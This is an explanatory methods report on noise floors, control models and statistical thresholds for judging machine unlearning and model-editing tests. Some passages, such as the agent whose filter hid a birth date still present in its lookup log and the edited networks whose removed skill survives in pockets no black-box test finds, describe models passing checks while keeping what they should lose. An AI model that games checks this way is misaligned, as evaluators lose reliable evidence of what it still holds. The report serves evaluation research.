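# Noise floors and admissibility thresholds for capability tests in unlearning and model editing

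## What noise floors, control models and admissible tests are

Machine unlearning and model editing are techniques for changing a language model after training. Unlearning makes the model behave as if it had not learned certain data or a certain capability. Model editing changes one chosen fact or behaviour, usually by slightly adjusting the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Both are meant to make a narrow change, and evaluators check whether they did by running capability tests, which are sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. These tests sometimes give wrong results, and an evaluator who does not know how often this happens cannot tell a failed intervention from a bad test.

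Evaluators can check a capability test as experimental scientists ordinarily do, by first running it on cases with a known answer. A control model is a model for which the evaluator already knows the correct verdict. The noise floor is the spread of test results across control models on which the intervention had no effect.

*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tests unlearning methods on invented personal data. One question asks for Robert Gill's date of birth, which is 17 March 1999. Suppose a company has fine-tuned a model, or trained it further, on customer files that include this record. Gill asks for deletion, and the company adjusts the existing model because retraining would cost too much. For editing, *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome.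 A good edit should also work when the same fact is worded differently, and it should leave the Louvre in Paris.

After either intervention, a forgetting test checks whether the target is gone (or changed as intended), and a retention test checks whether everything else is intact. For edits, the degree to which unrelated behaviour stays unchanged is called locality.

### Four ways to be wrong

Both kinds of test can fail a good model or pass a bad one.

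A model can fail a forgetting test even if it never had the knowledge. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned small language models with and without 200 records, then applied membership inference, which uses a model's loss on a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. A score of 0.5 means the guess is no better than chance, and distance from 0.5 in either direction counts as a trace of the records. In one setting, the model that had never trained on the records scored 0.257, which taken at face value would indicate a failed deletion.

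A model can also pass a test while still holding the information it was meant to lose. Many benchmarks check only the final answer, and Yu and colleagues point out that this cannot distinguish a model that has lost Gill's birthday from one that withholds it. In their case, the model was an agent that looked up records in a database. A filter removed the date from the answer, but the date remained word for word in the log of what the lookup returned. The date was stored in the database, not the weights, so the case illustrates what the test can miss but does not show that weight-based unlearning failed. Tests can also miss retained facts if they don't reword the questions. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) taught models made-up facts and then tried to remove them. Models that a common criterion rated adequate still knew the facts when the questions were reworded.

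Retention tests raise false alarms too. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, ran a standard locality test on an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Among the questions where the model's answer agreed with the dataset, strict matching against the expected wording marked only about 0.5% correct. Such matching rejects "MIT" if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

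In the remaining case, a test misses real damage. Another common locality test checks only whether the model still prefers the old answer to the new one on neighbouring questions. If the Eiffel Tower edit had made the model vague about the Louvre, the model would still pass as long as it ranked Paris above Rome. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, found a related gap in activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs but leaves its weights unchanged. Interventions that stayed within a set loss on three protected benchmarks could still degrade skills those benchmarks didn't cover.

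The two questions are also hard to answer separately, because a badly damaged model forgets everything. Gulati and Wunder tried one unlearning method at a range of strengths, and at four of them the average membership score suggested successful forgetting. At all four, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) had risen at least twelvefold on text it should have kept.

### Error rates, and two meanings of "specificity"

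The false failure rate is the share of control models that should pass a test but fail it. Test specificity is one minus that rate. Test sensitivity is the share of models with a real defect, such as remaining knowledge or a lost skill, that the test detects.

Raj uses "specificity" to describe whether an effect depends on the chosen steering direction or would follow from any disturbance. Editing papers use the word differently. Liu and colleagues treat it as another name for edit locality, and *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) uses "specificity", "locality" and "neighborhood success" for much the same idea. *CounterMoral* (2026) has a "neighbourhood score" on which higher numbers are worse.

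From here on, "locality" describes an edit and "test specificity" describes a test. They need separate names because the unedited Llama model scores near zero even though its locality is perfect. Nothing about the model has changed, so its score reflects only the test.

### The kinds of control model

Different controls isolate different reasons why a score might move. A checkpoint, in the table, is a stored copy of a model's weights.

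| Control | How an evaluator makes it | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Same checkpoint, run again | Score the stored model a second time | How far does the score move through computation alone? |
| Null refit | Repeat the original training on the same data with new randomness and no deletion | How far apart do two equally valid trainings land? |
| Retrained reference | Train by the same procedure without the data to be forgotten | What score does a model get if the data were never there? |
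| Sham intervention | Make a change of comparable size that is not aimed at the target | Would any disturbance of this size have done the same? |
| Positive control | Take a case with a known real effect | Can the test detect an effect at all? |

Measuring the same frozen checkpoint twice can give different results. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), a study of small groups of neurons inside models, re-measured some of its results with a different batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The largest discrepancies were between 0.125 and 0.5 logits, the raw scores that a model converts into word probabilities. The study's threshold for an interaction between neurons was three times the largest discrepancy or 5% of the full effect, whichever was larger.

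New training randomness can also change a model, and so can routine updates. Gulati and Wunder therefore add a routine update to their null refits, training the model on 200 new records without deleting any. *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* (2026) uses two groups of control models, one retrained with the deleted period and one without it, each under several random seeds. The audit then compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. A single retrained model would not allow this comparison, because it is only one of the many models that training without the data could have produced.

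Sham interventions matter because untargeted disturbances also change a model's behaviour. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), steering a model in a random direction shifted the study's main behavioural score by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The targeted directions shifted it much further, so the effect survived, but a comparison with no steering at all would have overstated how much of the shift was due to the choice of direction. "Comparable size" can also be defined in more than one way. Raj uses random directions of equal length, directions computed from shuffled labels, and directions that disturb unrelated output by an equal amount.

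A positive control checks that a test can detect a fault known to be present. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026), an audit from outside the unlearning field, planted known faults in each model for this purpose. Without that check, the paper would have published three false clean verdicts on models that had loaded in a broken state. Under its rule, a clean verdict counts only if the positive control succeeds on the same loaded checkpoint.

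Before any unlearning, a model that holds both the facts to forget and the facts to keep can serve as a control for both the forgetting test and the retention test. It should fail the first and pass the second. Yang and Yeung ran this control in 45 combinations of model and random seed. Their forgetting screen correctly rejected it all 45 times, but their fixed retention threshold also rejected it 41 times, even though the model held the retained facts by construction.

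### What a failure is worth

Suppose evaluators run a retention test on 100 unedited models, and 12 fail. The false failure rate is about 12%, so if an edited model fails the same test, the failure is weak evidence of damage.

How weak depends on how often edits do harm and how often the test catches it. Say that one edit in ten does damage and that the test detects 60% of damaged models. Among 1,000 edited models, 100 have damage and 60 of those fail. The other 900 are sound, and 108 of them fail. Only 60 of the 168 failures, a little over a third, point to real damage. With a false failure rate of 1% the sound models would contribute 9 failures, and 60 out of 69 would be real. (How many controls it takes to know such a rate with any precision is a question for the statistics.)

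### Pass, fail, inconclusive

An admissibility threshold is the error rate or reading on controls that a test must meet before its result for an intervention counts. Gulati and Wunder use a membership test to judge unlearning methods only if retrained models average between 0.45 and 0.55 on it.

A test therefore needs three possible verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A result can be inconclusive because the test failed its controls or because repeated runs disagree. Gulati and Wunder, for example, call a method's setting inconclusive when some random seeds pass and others fail. A result can also be inconclusive because the test's smallest detectable effect is larger than the change that matters. The smallest detectable effect is the smallest true change that the test finds with a stated probability at a stated false failure rate. Yang and Yeung's screen was an extreme case. With four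 comparison facts per model, it could not have rejected any candidate, however much a model retained, and it rejected none of 820. With sixteen facts, it rejected 498.

For the same reason, a pass requires more than failing to detect a difference. An equivalence test requires evidence that the difference is within a stated tolerance. When the tolerance was set to the variation between retrainings, only 28% of the 322 candidates that survived the improved screen were equivalent to a model that had never learned the facts.

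*Operational Identity* (2026), which sets out a general scheme for audits, treats a system with an indeterminate result as unexamined, not as free of problems. Otherwise, a system that nobody can examine could be presented as conforming. An inconclusive result doesn't show that the audit method is faulty either, and an honest audit may produce little else. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) applied six checks on the audit itself to ten pairs of model and safety benchmark and confirmed none of the pairs. They note that none could have been confirmed, because two of the six checks were still only proposals.

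### Which control fits which claim

"The model has unlearned X" can mean that certain training data no longer influences the model, that the model has lost a capability, or that it no longer produces certain outputs. Researchers disagree about which of these should count as unlearning.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for the removal of training influence, where the data to forget is exactly specified and the result is nearly indistinguishable from a model retrained on everything else. They would give refusal training, suppression and editing their own names and baselines. Triantafillou and colleagues instead call the removal of particular examples' influence "untraining", and reserve "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour those examples represent.

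*Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rejects the retrained model as the standard for systems that generate text or images. They argue that retraining is usually too expensive, and that similarity to a retrained model's parameters is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping target content out of the outputs. They define success as suppressing the target under varied prompts while preserving other behaviour. The cost argument is weaker because, as Yoon and colleagues reply to similar objections, an expensive reference does not change what a deletion claim means. The argument about parameter similarity is right about suppression, which is a good reason to treat suppression as a separate claim with its own controls.

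If the claim is that Gill's record no longer influences the model, the control is a reference model retrained on all the same data except that record. The reference may still give his birthday correctly because another document contains it. A correctly unlearned model should then give it too, and a forgetting test that requires both models to get it wrong would wrongly fail them.

Testing whether a capability, such as hazardous knowledge of chemistry, has been removed requires a reference model trained without any examples of it. Triantafillou and colleagues concede that it may be impossible in practice to list those examples. They also warn against using membership inference for this test, since a model can lose every trace of the examples in the forget set and still keep the knowledge. When full retraining is infeasible, Yoon and colleagues accept stand-ins, such as a smaller retraining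 study or a checkpoint from before the model was trained on the data, if the evaluator states what the stand-in approximates.

The untreated model is a useful control for testing output suppression because it shows what the model could do beforehand and what the questions elicit when nothing suppresses the answer. Yu and colleagues score against this kind of no-intervention baseline. A retrained model is an unsuitable control here because it may freely state what the policy forbids. The locality test for an edit similarly needs the unedited model as its control.

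This report keeps "unlearning" as the umbrella term and specifies the claim wherever it matters. Yoon and colleagues call a similar arrangement a reasonable compromise if each qualifier comes with its own guarantee and baseline. Other terms also vary between papers. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* uses "noise floor" only for the discrepancy between runs of one checkpoint, which is narrower than the definition here. Yang and Yeung call the model trained without the deleted data a "matched retraining reference". *Can You Delete a Year of Market Data?* calls that model the "oracle" and uses "reference" for a model that did train on the data.

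## The statistics of controls, questions and thresholds

A handful of control models gives only a poor estimate of a test's false failure rate. Test scores are uncertain too, because each one comes from a limited set of questions and a model may answer the same question differently on another run. A test with fewer questions can detect only larger changes.

### How many controls an error rate needs

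Let p be the true false failure rate and n the number of control models. If the controls are independent, each passes with probability 1 − p, and all n pass with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose that all of them did pass. A rate of zero would explain this, but so would a small positive rate, and the evaluator wants to know how large p could still be. The usual convention rules out any p under which such a clean record had less than a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

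p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3 controls the bound is 63%, so a test could pass all three and still fail most sound models. For 30 controls the bound is 9.5%. It takes at least 59 controls to bring it under 5% and 299 to bring it under 1%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) also gives the figure of 299 for prompts that draw no harmful output from a model. Above about 30 controls, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound.

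If k of the n controls fail, the upper bound is the value of p at which k or fewer failures would have a 5% chance. A single failure raises the number of controls needed for a 5% bound from 59 to 93. In the earlier example, where 12 of 100 unedited models failed, the 90% interval runs from about 7% to 19%. If one edit in ten does damage and the test's sensitivity is 60%, the share of failures that reflect real damage could be anywhere from a quarter to a half across that interval.

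Telling two low failure rates apart takes more controls than bounding one. Suppose an evaluator wants evidence that a test fails 0.5% of sound models rather than 1%. A run of n trials with no failures is more likely under the lower rate by a factor of (0.995/0.99)^n. Kaur calculates that this factor reaches two at 138 trials and ten at 458.

All these calculations treat the controls as independent, but controls that share a base model rarely are. If 30 controls come from training each of three base models with ten random seeds, and the base model largely determines whether a control fails, the ten seeds for each model mostly repeat one observation. A standard correction divides the number of controls, n, by 1 + (g − 1)ρ, where g is the number of controls per base model and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ρ at 0, the 30 controls count as 30 and the bound is 9.5%. At 0.5, they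 count as about 5.5 and the bound is roughly 42%. At 1, they count as 3 and the bound is 63%.

Yang and Yeung report that their selection procedure never chose an unlearning method that only suppresses answers, across 45 combinations of model and seed. The upper bound on how often it would do so is 6.4% if all 45 combinations are independent and 28.3% if only the nine model architectures are. Running more seeds is the easiest way to make controls, but it may add little evidence about how the test behaves on another base model.

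### Setting a threshold from the controls' scores

If a test produces a score, evaluators can use the controls to decide how low a score has to be before it counts as a failure. The simplest method uses ranks. Let b be the number of controls that score as badly as the edited model or worse. The p-value, which is the probability of so bad a rank if the edit did nothing, is

(b + 1)/(n + 1)

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves this formula for random reshufflings of a dataset. It also applies to control models if they are exchangeable with the edited one. In that case, if the edit had no effect, the edited model would be one more draw from the same source, and each of the n + 1 models would be equally likely to score worst. The 1s added in the formula count the edited model itself.

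With n controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which occurs when the edited model scores below every control. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least 19 controls, and a test at the 1% level needs 99. With 3 controls, the p-value can't fall below 25%, however badly the model has collapsed. Some software omits the 1 added to the numerator and denominator, and can report a p-value of exactly zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that this often raises the rate of false rejections, and that the danger is greatest when correcting for multiple tests, since a p-value of zero survives any correction.

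If an evaluator uses the worst score among 19 controls as a permanent threshold, the false failure rate is 5% only on average. The true rate depends on which 19 controls were drawn, and it exceeds 5% with probability 0.95^19, or 38%. With 59 controls, this probability falls below 5%. Nineteen controls are enough to test one edited model, but a threshold for repeated use needs about three times as many.

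Evaluators with fewer controls can assume that the scores follow a normal distribution and place the threshold a certain number of standard deviations below the controls' mean. For a 5% rate, the distance is 1.7 standard deviations with 30 controls and 3.4 with 3. This calculation depends on the shape of the distribution's tail, and three controls are too few to determine that shape.

### Noise from the questions

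*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a much larger set of possible questions. A score then has a standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the score on the whole set. For right-or-wrong questions, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is the accuracy and N is the number of questions. With 500 questions and 70% accuracy, it is about 2.0 percentage points.

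When a model answers the same 500 questions before and after an edit, a hard question lowers both scores, so its difficulty largely cancels out of the difference. Adding the squared standard errors of the two scores ignores this, because it treats the scores as independent. That method gives the difference a standard error of 2.9 points.

A paired analysis compares the two runs on each question. Let L be the share of questions that go from right to wrong between the runs, and G the share that go from wrong to right. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) derives the variance of the difference on one question as L + G − (L − G)². Dividing this by the number of questions, N, and taking the square root gives the paired standard error.

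Suppose 10% of the answers flip between two runs of an untouched model, evenly in both directions. Then L and G are both 0.05, the variance is 0.10, and the paired standard error is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. A normal variable falls more than 1.645 standard errors below its mean 5% of the time, so the one-sided 5% threshold is a drop of 2.3 points, or about 12 questions.

A model whose true drop equals the 2.3-point threshold would fail only half the time, since noise is as likely to raise its score as to lower it. For the test to detect a drop with 80% probability, the true drop must exceed the threshold by 0.84 standard errors. The smallest drop it can detect with that probability is therefore (1.645 + 0.84) × 1.4, or 3.5 points.

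| 500 questions, 70% accuracy | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the difference | 1.4 points | 2.9 points |
| One-sided 5% threshold | 2.3 points | 4.8 points |
| Smallest effect detected with 80% power | 3.5 points | 7.2 points |

Miller's formula uses a two-sided test, which can detect improvements as well as drops. Its multiplier is 2.8 instead of 2.5, which raises the smallest detectable effect to 4.0 points. A one-sided test is reasonable for a retention check if evaluators decide beforehand to test only for a drop.

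Halving the error takes four times as many questions. At the same 10% flip rate, detecting a one-point drop would take about 6,200 questions. The smallest detectable change also depends on the model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) tested whether fine-tuned models had become more self-interested, using 30 questions with six wordings each. The smallest shift the test could detect was about 3 points in a model that gave the desired answer 95% of the time, and 6.5 to 11 points in models with more variable answers.

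Evaluators can also collect several answers per question and average them. Two runs of one frozen model differ only because the model generates its answers partly at random, so four answers per question in each run would halve the error in the example to 0.7 points. An edit may lower scores on some questions but not others, and averaging does not remove that variation. In a hypothetical example from Miller with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten lowers the smallest detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, collecting more answers per question would never bring it below 6.6 points.

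Miller advises against reducing randomness by lowering the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, because this changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation within questions into larger differences between questions. In unlearning and editing tests, it can also make the noise floor misleading. At temperature zero, two runs of a frozen model agree on nearly every answer, so the noise floor appears to be close to zero. A harmless change to the weights could then flip a few near-tied answers and exceed the threshold. Rerunning the same checkpoint cannot show how often this happens, so evaluators also need controls whose weights have changed.

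Related questions reduce precision in the same way as related controls. An unlearning test might ask about 100 facts in five wordings each. If a model gets either all five wordings of a fact right or all five wrong, the 500 questions carry only as much information as 100, and the paired standard error rises from 1.4 to 3.2 points. Miller's clustered standard error also handles partial correlation, by adding the covariances between scores in the same group. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered error was about three times the ordinary one. Kaplan accounts for the correlation by resampling each question with all its wordings.

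### McNemar's test on the answers that changed

In a paired comparison, McNemar's test leaves out the questions that a model gets right both times or wrong both times, because they don't show the direction of a change. If the edit did nothing, each changed answer is as likely to be a loss as a gain, so the number of losses should follow the same distribution as the number of heads in an equal number of fair coin tosses. Wang describes the same calculation as a sign test and shows that, apart from a small approximation, it agrees with the paired variance above and with the bootstrap, which redraws the questions at random many times.

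Suppose that 50 of the 500 answers change after an edit, with 31 lost and 19 gained. The net loss is 12 questions, or 2.4 points. Dividing 12 by √50 gives 1.70 standard errors, just past the one-sided 5% threshold of 1.645. But with only 50 changed answers, the error in the normal approximation is large enough to affect the result. If losses and gains were equally likely, the exact probability of 31 or more losses would be 5.9%, so the exact test does not reject at the 5% level. Rejection would require at least 32 losses against 18 gains, a drop of 2.8 points.

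The coin-toss argument fails if evaluators use the same baseline run to select questions and to measure the change in score. Suppose they keep only the 350 questions that the original model answered correctly. Its baseline score is then 100%, so a second run of the unedited model can only match or lower it. If 25 answers change from right to wrong, the score falls by about 7 points without any edit. Evaluators can avoid this by selecting questions on one run and measuring the baseline on another.

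### Several tests at once

Studies usually run more than one retention test. If an untouched model has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent tests, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one (1 − 0.95^10). Failures on tests of related skills tend to occur together, which usually lowers this chance. However the tests are related, the chance of at least one failure cannot exceed the sum of the individual chances, here 50%.

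That sum leads to the simplest correction, Bonferroni's. For K tests and an overall error rate α, an evaluator runs each test at level α/K, which is 0.5% for ten tests and an overall rate of 5%. Holm's procedure gives the same protection and rejects at least as often. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with α/K, the second with α/(K − 1), the third with α/(K − 2), and so on. The evaluator stops at the first p-value that exceeds its limit, and every test before it counts as a failure.

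Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false rejection. To see why, suppose the edit had no effect on M of the K skills. When the procedure reaches the first of those M tests, it has done at most K − M others, so the limit for that test is at most α/M. A false rejection therefore requires at least one of the M p-values to fall below α/M, which has probability at most α.

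The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of rejections that are false. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank i whose p-value is at most iα/K, and rejects the null hypothesis for that test and every test ranked before it. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some forms of positive dependence.

The six smallest p-values from an invented set of ten tests show the difference. The remaining four are all above 0.15.

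| Rank | p-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.021 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |

Without a correction, six tests reject. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps five of them, Holm keeps three, and Bonferroni keeps two.

On an untouched model every rejection is false, so the false discovery rate and the family-wise error rate are the same. They diverge once some tests detect real damage, because Benjamini–Hochberg then allows a few false rejections among the true ones. That is acceptable when a team screens many edits and will re-examine the flagged ones. If the team will report each failed test as a damaged skill, Holm is the safer choice.

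Either correction works only if it covers every test the team ran. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing model evaluations, applies the correction to all pairwise comparisons between models, so a user cannot correct only for the comparisons reported in the paper.

Corrections also make real damage harder to detect. In the 500-question example, testing at 0.5% instead of 5% raises the smallest detectable effect from 3.5 to 4.8 points. If the p-values are rank-based, corrections also require more controls. Holm can't reject anything unless the smallest of the ten p-values is at most 0.5%. The smallest possible p-value with n controls is 1/(n + 1), so the evaluator needs at least 199 controls, compared with 19 for a single test at 5%.

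### Tests that cannot reject at all

Yang and Yeung derived a general form of this limit after finding it in their own screen for leftover knowledge. The screen compares m facts that a candidate model should have forgotten with n probes, which are invented facts of the same kind that the candidate never learned. For each fact, it measures the candidate's prediction error relative to that of the base model, which had learned neither set. If the candidate still knows the facts it should have forgotten, its relative error should be lower on them than on the probes.

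An exact rank test sorts all m + n values together. If no knowledge remains, the forgotten facts are equally likely to occupy any set of m positions, and there are C(m + n, m) such sets. The evidence of leftover knowledge is strongest when the forgotten facts occupy the m lowest positions. This is only one of the equally likely sets, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/C(m + n, m).

With K candidate models, Holm's procedure begins by comparing the smallest p-value with α/K. If even the smallest possible p-value is above that limit, the procedure stops before it has rejected anything. The screen can therefore exclude a candidate only if

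C(m + n, m) ≥ K/α

The formula contains no scores, so the limit holds whatever the candidates retain. With a single edited model and n controls, m is 1 and C(n + 1, 1) is n + 1, which gives the same floor as the ranking of control models.

In most of the study's model groups there were 20 candidates, and α was 0.05, so the design needed at least 400 arrangements.

| Forgotten facts | Probes | Arrangements | Smallest p-value | Can it get below 0.25%? |
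|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 70 | 1.4% | No |
| 4 | 7 | 330 | 0.30% | No |
| 4 | 8 | 495 | 0.20% | Yes |
| 4 | 16 | 4,845 | 0.02% | Yes |

This explains why the exact screen excluded 0 of 820 candidates with 4 probes and 498 with 16. With 16 probes, 238 candidates had the smallest p-value the design allowed. The 4-probe design would have worked for a single candidate, because its smallest possible p-value, 1.4%, is below 5%. It failed because of the correction for twenty candidates, and a table of results would have shown 820 passes.

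More probes were the obvious remedy because they add almost no work. The model only has to score them, whereas adding forgotten facts would change what it has to learn and unlearn. Meeting the bound makes a rejection possible, but not necessarily likely. Whether the screen can detect a modest remnant of knowledge still depends on its smallest detectable effect.

### Why "no significant drop" is not "no drop"

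An equivalence test starts from the null hypothesis that the change is large enough to matter, so a model cannot pass merely because the test was weak. The evaluator first sets a tolerance δ, the largest change that would not matter, and then runs two one-sided tests. The null hypothesis is a drop of δ or more in one test and a rise of δ or more in the other. If both are rejected at the 5% level, the evaluator can claim equivalence. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between −δ and +δ.

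In the 500-question example, the paired standard error is 1.4 points. A 1-point drop in the edited model's score is below the 2.3-point threshold, so it is not significant. But the 90% interval runs from a drop of 3.3 points to a rise of 1.3. If the tolerance is 3 points, the result is inconclusive, because the interval includes drops of more than 3 points and the evaluator has shown neither damage nor equivalence.

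Showing equivalence here would take an observed change of less than 0.7 points, or at most three questions out of 500. An unedited model would meet this criterion only a little over a third of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take either a tolerance of 4.1 points or about 950 questions. If only losses matter, as in many retention tests, only the test against a drop is needed. Both directions matter in a comparison with a retrained reference, because a model can also score lower on the deleted facts than one that was never trained on them.

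To claim that all ten skills are within tolerance, an evaluator needs all ten equivalence tests to succeed but does not have to correct for the number of tests. If any skill has changed by more than δ, the claim is false, and the evaluator will accept it only if that skill's test wrongly succeeds, which happens at most 5% of the time. The drawback is that a model that is within tolerance on every skill must pass all ten tests.

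Kaplan reports the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval and leaves readers to judge whether it is narrow enough. In the example above, that range would be ±3.3 points. He offers ±5 points as a reference but acknowledges that he did not set it before the measurements. That omission weakens any claim of equivalence, because someone who has seen the interval can always choose a tolerance that contains it.

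Most survivors of Yang and Yeung's improved screen failed their equivalence test. The median distance from the never-learned level was 1.93 nats (a unit of prediction error), about twice the tolerance of 0.93.

### What no finite test can certify

An equivalence test can show that a model's average score stays within a tolerance on questions like those in the test, but it cannot rule out that some input brings the removed skill back. Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that no finite, deterministic black-box test, in which the tester sees only inputs and outputs, can rule this out either.

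Their proof uses a small network as a counterexample. The network's inputs are each between 0 and 1. One output is positive when the network exercises a skill, and removal means that this output is zero or below at every point of some region. A tester tries a finite number of points, so there is a gap between two neighbouring values of their first coordinates.

Three extra neurons can produce a tent-shaped bump that lies inside this gap and is zero everywhere else. The edit in the proof adds the bump to the output and lowers the whole output by half the bump's height. Every tested point then gives a negative value, so the skill appears to be gone, but the output is still positive near the centre of the gap. This positive region can be arbitrarily narrow. A second skill can remain intact, so the edit would also pass a retention test.

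Choosing each test point based on earlier answers does not help. If a deterministic procedure of this kind is run on a model that has lost the skill, a tall enough bump can be placed between the points it queries. The altered model has the skill but gives the same answers at those points, so the procedure must reach the same verdict. Any such procedure that ever approves a correct edit will therefore also approve some edit that failed to remove the skill.

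The proof does not apply to a randomised test, but such a test gives only a probability. If the pocket makes up a share s of the region, N random points all miss it with probability (1 − s)^N, the same expression as for a clean set of controls. The test can therefore bound the size of a surviving pocket but cannot show that there is none.

The problem also arose without anyone constructing it. Uddin and colleagues searched 320 small trained networks for edits that passed a full grid of points, 1,000 random inputs and the retention checks even though the skill survived. They found three, all among the 160 networks with four or five inputs. Two million random points then hit none of the pockets, which puts their size below about 1.5 millionths of the input space.

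The theorem is about continuous inputs. A language model's inputs are discrete tokens, so the number of prompts up to a given length is finite. A tester could try them all in principle, but there are far too many to do so in practice.

Uddin and colleagues replace testing with proofs that use the network's weights. For the smallest networks, a solver proves that no input in a given region violates the claim. For a standard two-layer transformer, they compute guaranteed limits on the output. This method never proves a false claim, but it can fail to prove a true one. Both kinds of proof cover only a bounded region of inputs. For the two-layer model, the region is a small neighbourhood in the space of embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Changing a single token moves the embedding about 324 times the radius of that neighbourhood, so the result does not extend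 to differently worded prompts.

The certificates also assume that the skill, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder, has an exact definition that a computer can check. The paper acknowledges that harmful capabilities in real models have no such definition and presents the method as a proof of concept.

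## How much scores move when nothing has been done to the model

The calculations in the last section used an assumed amount of noise, such as 10% of answers flipping between two runs. Evaluators have to measure the real amount, which depends on what they repeat. They can ask the same model the same questions again, ask it new questions of the same kind, or retrain the model and test it again. Researchers disagree about which of these variations belong in the noise floor.

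### Asking again and asking something else

Wang distinguishes two sources of noise in benchmark scores. Prediction noise arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from the random draw of questions. Their variances add up to the total variance. Rerunning a benchmark shows only the prediction noise, because the questions stay the same. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions deterministically, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Every rerun would reproduce the two-question lead, but another 100 questions could easily reverse it.

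*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (Gkountouras, Jukić and Titov, 2026) reports noise from both answer sampling and the choice of problems for one test, 83 problems from the AMC 2023 mathematics competition. An untouched Qwen3-4B model, scored three times with 32 answers averaged per problem, got 66.0%, 67.2% and 65.7%, a standard deviation of 0.8 points. With one answer per problem, the standard deviation would have been about 4.5 points. Judged by the 0.8-point figure alone, two models differ reliably once their scores are about 2.2 points apart. Two of the trained models in the study are 3.1 points apart, but resampling the problems gave a 95% interval for this difference of −0.3 to 6.9 points, which includes zero.

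Data noise does not matter if the claim concerns only the questions on the test. Wang's example is a driving test with a published list of questions. Some forgetting tests are similar. If a deletion request names 200 records and the test covers all 200, there are no other records to generalise to, although each question could still have been worded in many other ways. A retention test is almost always used to measure a wider range of skills than its questions cover, so it needs an allowance for data noise.

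Wang measured prediction noise and data noise on more than 100,000 pairs of models, compared question by question. Prediction noise was usually larger at sampling temperatures between 0.7 and 1. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half of that from prediction noise. It was about a sixth for two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Averaging several answers per question therefore helps most when the two models are similar, as an edited model and its original usually are. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, combining this averaging with question-by-question comparison reduces the smallest significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4. All these measurements come from tests with right and wrong answers.

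Evaluators without their own measurements can start from a rule of thumb that Wang found to hold on many benchmarks. With one answer per question, the paired standard error of the difference between two models is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. At 70% accuracy on 500 questions, that is 2.0 points, compared with 1.4 in the earlier example. The rule describes typical pairs of language models, so it probably overestimates the standard error for an edited model and its original.

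Prediction noise is best estimated from the individual answers, by first measuring how much they vary on each question. Running the benchmark five times and taking the standard deviation of the five scores doesn't use that information. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, the variance of the estimate based on scores was about 500 times that of the estimate based on individual answers.

### Training again

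That shortcut works only if randomness affects each question separately. A new training seed can change many answers together, so measuring its effect on the score requires training more models.

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. After weeks of comparing training data and recipes, they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the added layers and the order of the data. Each model answered the same 1,000 questions with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token.

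| Seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The scores span 7.7 points, more than any effect the researchers had measured from changing the data or the recipe. They put the sampling error of a 1,000-question test at ±3.4 points and describe the variation between training runs as roughly twice as large, so they consider that variation the error bar that matters.

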